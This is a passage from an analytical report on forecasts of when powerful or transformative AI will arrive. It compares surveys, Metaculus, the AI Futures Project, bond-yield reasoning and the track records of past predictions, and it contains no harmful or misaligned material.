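The institute's question also has a delay, because AGI could exist for some time before most of a panel agreed that it did. Its definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, so an AI that was a brilliant biologist, programmer and mathematician but a mediocre negotiator would not qualify, even though it would do most of what Amodei wants from powerful AI.

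### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one, has users who expect AI much sooner than the institute's panel does. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The weaker question requires one system to pass a few specific tests, including an exam for American school leavers and an old video game. The stronger one adds a long conversation test with expert judges and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Neither date is a forecast of powerful AI, because a system could in theory pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a laboratory.

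Forecasts on these questions have moved further than those in the surveys. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus's forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for the version with a robot. July's forecast of 2032 is slightly later than that, so the forecasters weren't just bringing their dates forward with every new model.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026

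The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit organisation behind *AI 2027*. Its staff forecast several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
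- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** the near-equivalent of powerful AI, able to automate all white-collar work.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave chances of 35 to 65% that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

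Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth doing) in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
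| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much more AI speeds up software research with each added ECI point | July to December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

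The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of the methods use figures from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate or the staff polls that METR treats as very weak evidence. If those figures are too high, the methods that use them will all be wrong.

There are also too few recent data points to determine the shape of the curve. Suppose AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, as one version of the full model assumes. Both linear and exponential growth fit those two points. If the multiplier keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it reaches 2.7 in November 2027, which would mean fast progress under human direction. If the part above 1 instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the multiplier reaches about 9.6 by then, which would be close to an explosion.

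The project acknowledges that its methods are fragile. Its earlier model relied on METR's time horizons, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in that approach, including that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also prepared the November forecast in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

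Some forecasters have moved their dates a long way, both later and earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved founder Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but someone who moves a date by years in one update can't have been very sure of the earlier date and may have to move it again.

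thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam objects more strongly, because he finds that agents' success on real work at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

Forecasters without a special interest in AI are more sceptical still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The 18% is presumably for the superforecasters,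 since the experts' median was already higher. METR's doubling at Anthropic would amount to four years of progress in two, which is less than six but makes the 8% look low.

Whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2035 matters much more for the 2036 limit than for the 2046 limit. Arrival in 2035 would leave 11 years before 2046, more than the 5 to 10 that Amodei expects the change to take, but only one year before 2036. Arrival in 2027 would leave nine years before 2036, which is within his range.

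### Arrival dates and transformation dates

| Who, and when | Event | Date of arrival | Date of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | – |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | – |
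| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | – |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI, then 50 to 100 years of biology | As early as 2026 | About 2031 to 2036 on an aggressive timeline |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | – | At least 10% by 2036 |

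The last column is nearly empty. Even Karnofsky's entry is partly a forecast of ability, because his detailed definition includes AI that could do most jobs. Estimating when the transformation would happen therefore means adding a lag to the AI's arrival date, and these surveys don't estimate that lag.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices may indicate whether investors expect AI to transform the world. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. The EMH in the title is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

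The argument works whether AI turns out well or badly. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Economists often write the relationship as

**real interest rate = impatience + (growth of consumption × how quickly extra money loses its value to people) + yearly risk of extinction**

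If the multiplier on growth is one, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish saw no increase close to that size in the bond market in early 2023, and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

By late 2025 the real yield on 30-year American government bonds had risen by about one percentage point, from around 1.5% to around 2.5%. That looks tiny beside 28, but a long bond reacts surprisingly weakly to a transformation that is merely possible. Suppose there is a 25% chance that by the time a 30-year bond repays its owner, the money will be worth almost nothing to them, because everyone is either enormously rich or dead. The owner would pay about 25% less for the bond today. Spread over 30 years, this discount adds only about one percentage point to the yearly yield. In general,

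**largest rise in yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ years to repayment**

where p is the chance of such a transformation before repayment.

| Chance of transformation before repayment | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The 30-year rate is therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation by the 2050s, but they could still give it a one in four chance. The ten-year rate is a more sensitive test. It rose by less than one percentage point over the same period, which is compatible with a chance of no more than about 10% by 2035.

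AI may not have caused even these rises. Governments borrowed heavily, central banks kept rates high to fight inflation, and AI companies began to borrow on a large scale for data centres, all of which can raise rates even if no one expects explosive growth. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means investors had come to expect slower growth or to see extreme outcomes as less likely.

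Bond prices are not conclusive evidence about AI's future effects. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but might have to keep paying for that bet for many years and would collect the winnings when money mattered least. Few investors have probably studied the question. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If most people expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get rich, they will save more now, and interest rates could fall even as investors become surer that AI will transform the economy.

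### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

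| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 | 28 years too slow, if the proof stands |
| Most of the panel: an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | A model reached it in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, August 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
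| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Most of the panel: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Slightly too slow |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Over 80% of Anthropic's own code in May 2026 | Too fast |
| Most of the panel: no large effects on GDP or employment by now | None visible | About right |

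The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected such a result around 2050, according to VentureBeat. A year later they moved that date to 2054, even though they brought forward the date for machines that can do every task. Todd did only slightly better, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread benchmark scores. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but can take as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so scores rise slowly for a while and then seem to jump.

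His comparison is fair, since he reports his misses, but it covers mostly benchmarks and revenue, which have both grown unusually fast. The last row of the table shows that the same people who underestimated AI's abilities were right that the economy would look much the same. Their mistake about when the abilities would arrive is therefore no sign that they overestimate how long the effects will take to follow. If anything, the record suggests that abilities can arrive years earlier than expected while their effects arrive about when expected.

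#### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells its story month by month, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. The story centres on 2027, which Kokotajlo still thought the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion. His median was already 2028 at publication, however, and other members of the team had later medians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the contributors calls it something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the contributor saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

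In an early grading, the AI Futures Project found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centres. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. By August 2026 the overall figure was 70 to 90%, according to Todd, and some things had moved faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

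By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, the scenario's most important prediction had gone from looking far too fast to looking slightly too slow. Exponential growth may explain this change, but it also shows how much the assessment depends on one uncertain estimate from one company. The scenario's boldest predictions, about superintelligence and its consequences, are for dates still in the future.

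#### Forecasts that were too early, or can't yet be scored

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". With only weeks of 2026 left, no known system meets his conditions, since agents still fail about two-thirds of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks. The word "could" makes his statement hard to refute, but anyone who planned around 2026 would have picked the wrong year. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule, since the figure was over 80% after 14 months at a company that uses AI more than almost any other.

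Older forecasts that overestimated the pace of AI progress are a better warning for anyone looking 20 years ahead. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also do other work.

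In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The typical AI researcher at the time didn't expect machines that could do every task until 2061. His estimate can't be scored yet, but it has held up well so far, as most forecasters would now put the chance of very capable AI by 2036 well above 10%. If the world hasn't changed by then, he won't have been wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. You can tell almost nothing about a forecaster's judgement from one such forecast. Scoring long-range forecasters would take dozens of forecasts, each with 20 years to run.

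### Who forecasts, and from what evidence

Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within about a year, and their skill didn't help them predict AI benchmark results. AI experts know more about the technology, but few have studied how firms, hospitals or governments change, and nobody has a proven record of predicting AI's effects on society 20 years ahead.

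Each group is also biased by who takes part. People who think AGI is near are more likely to found an organisation that forecasts it, or to forecast on Metaculus. AI Impacts surveys a much broader group, but nine in ten don't reply. In 2023 its researchers found that most groups within the sample responded at similar rates, which makes the low response less worrying. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Those people have seen models that outsiders haven't, so having too few of them could make the survey's dates too late.

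AI company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put it three to five years away, a few months after saying "as soon as 10 years". Both run companies that need investors, customers and staff to believe in rapid progress. That doesn't prove them wrong, and Todd's scores suggest that company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than most. Critics have interests too, such as protecting a reputation built on doubting the technology.

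Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them rely on the same few sources. METR's time horizons and its report on Anthropic inform the AI Futures Project's model, which in turn influences bloggers and Metaculus users. When several of these forecasters shortened their timelines in November, they were mostly reacting to one document with its best evidence removed. However, Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often disagree about timelines.

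Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish short timelines partly to persuade companies and governments to slow down, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, has reportedly read *AI 2027*. Their November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. Twenty days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. If a delay were much longer, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or had worked as a warning. Short timelines can also speed up AI development by convincing investors to pay for more chips.
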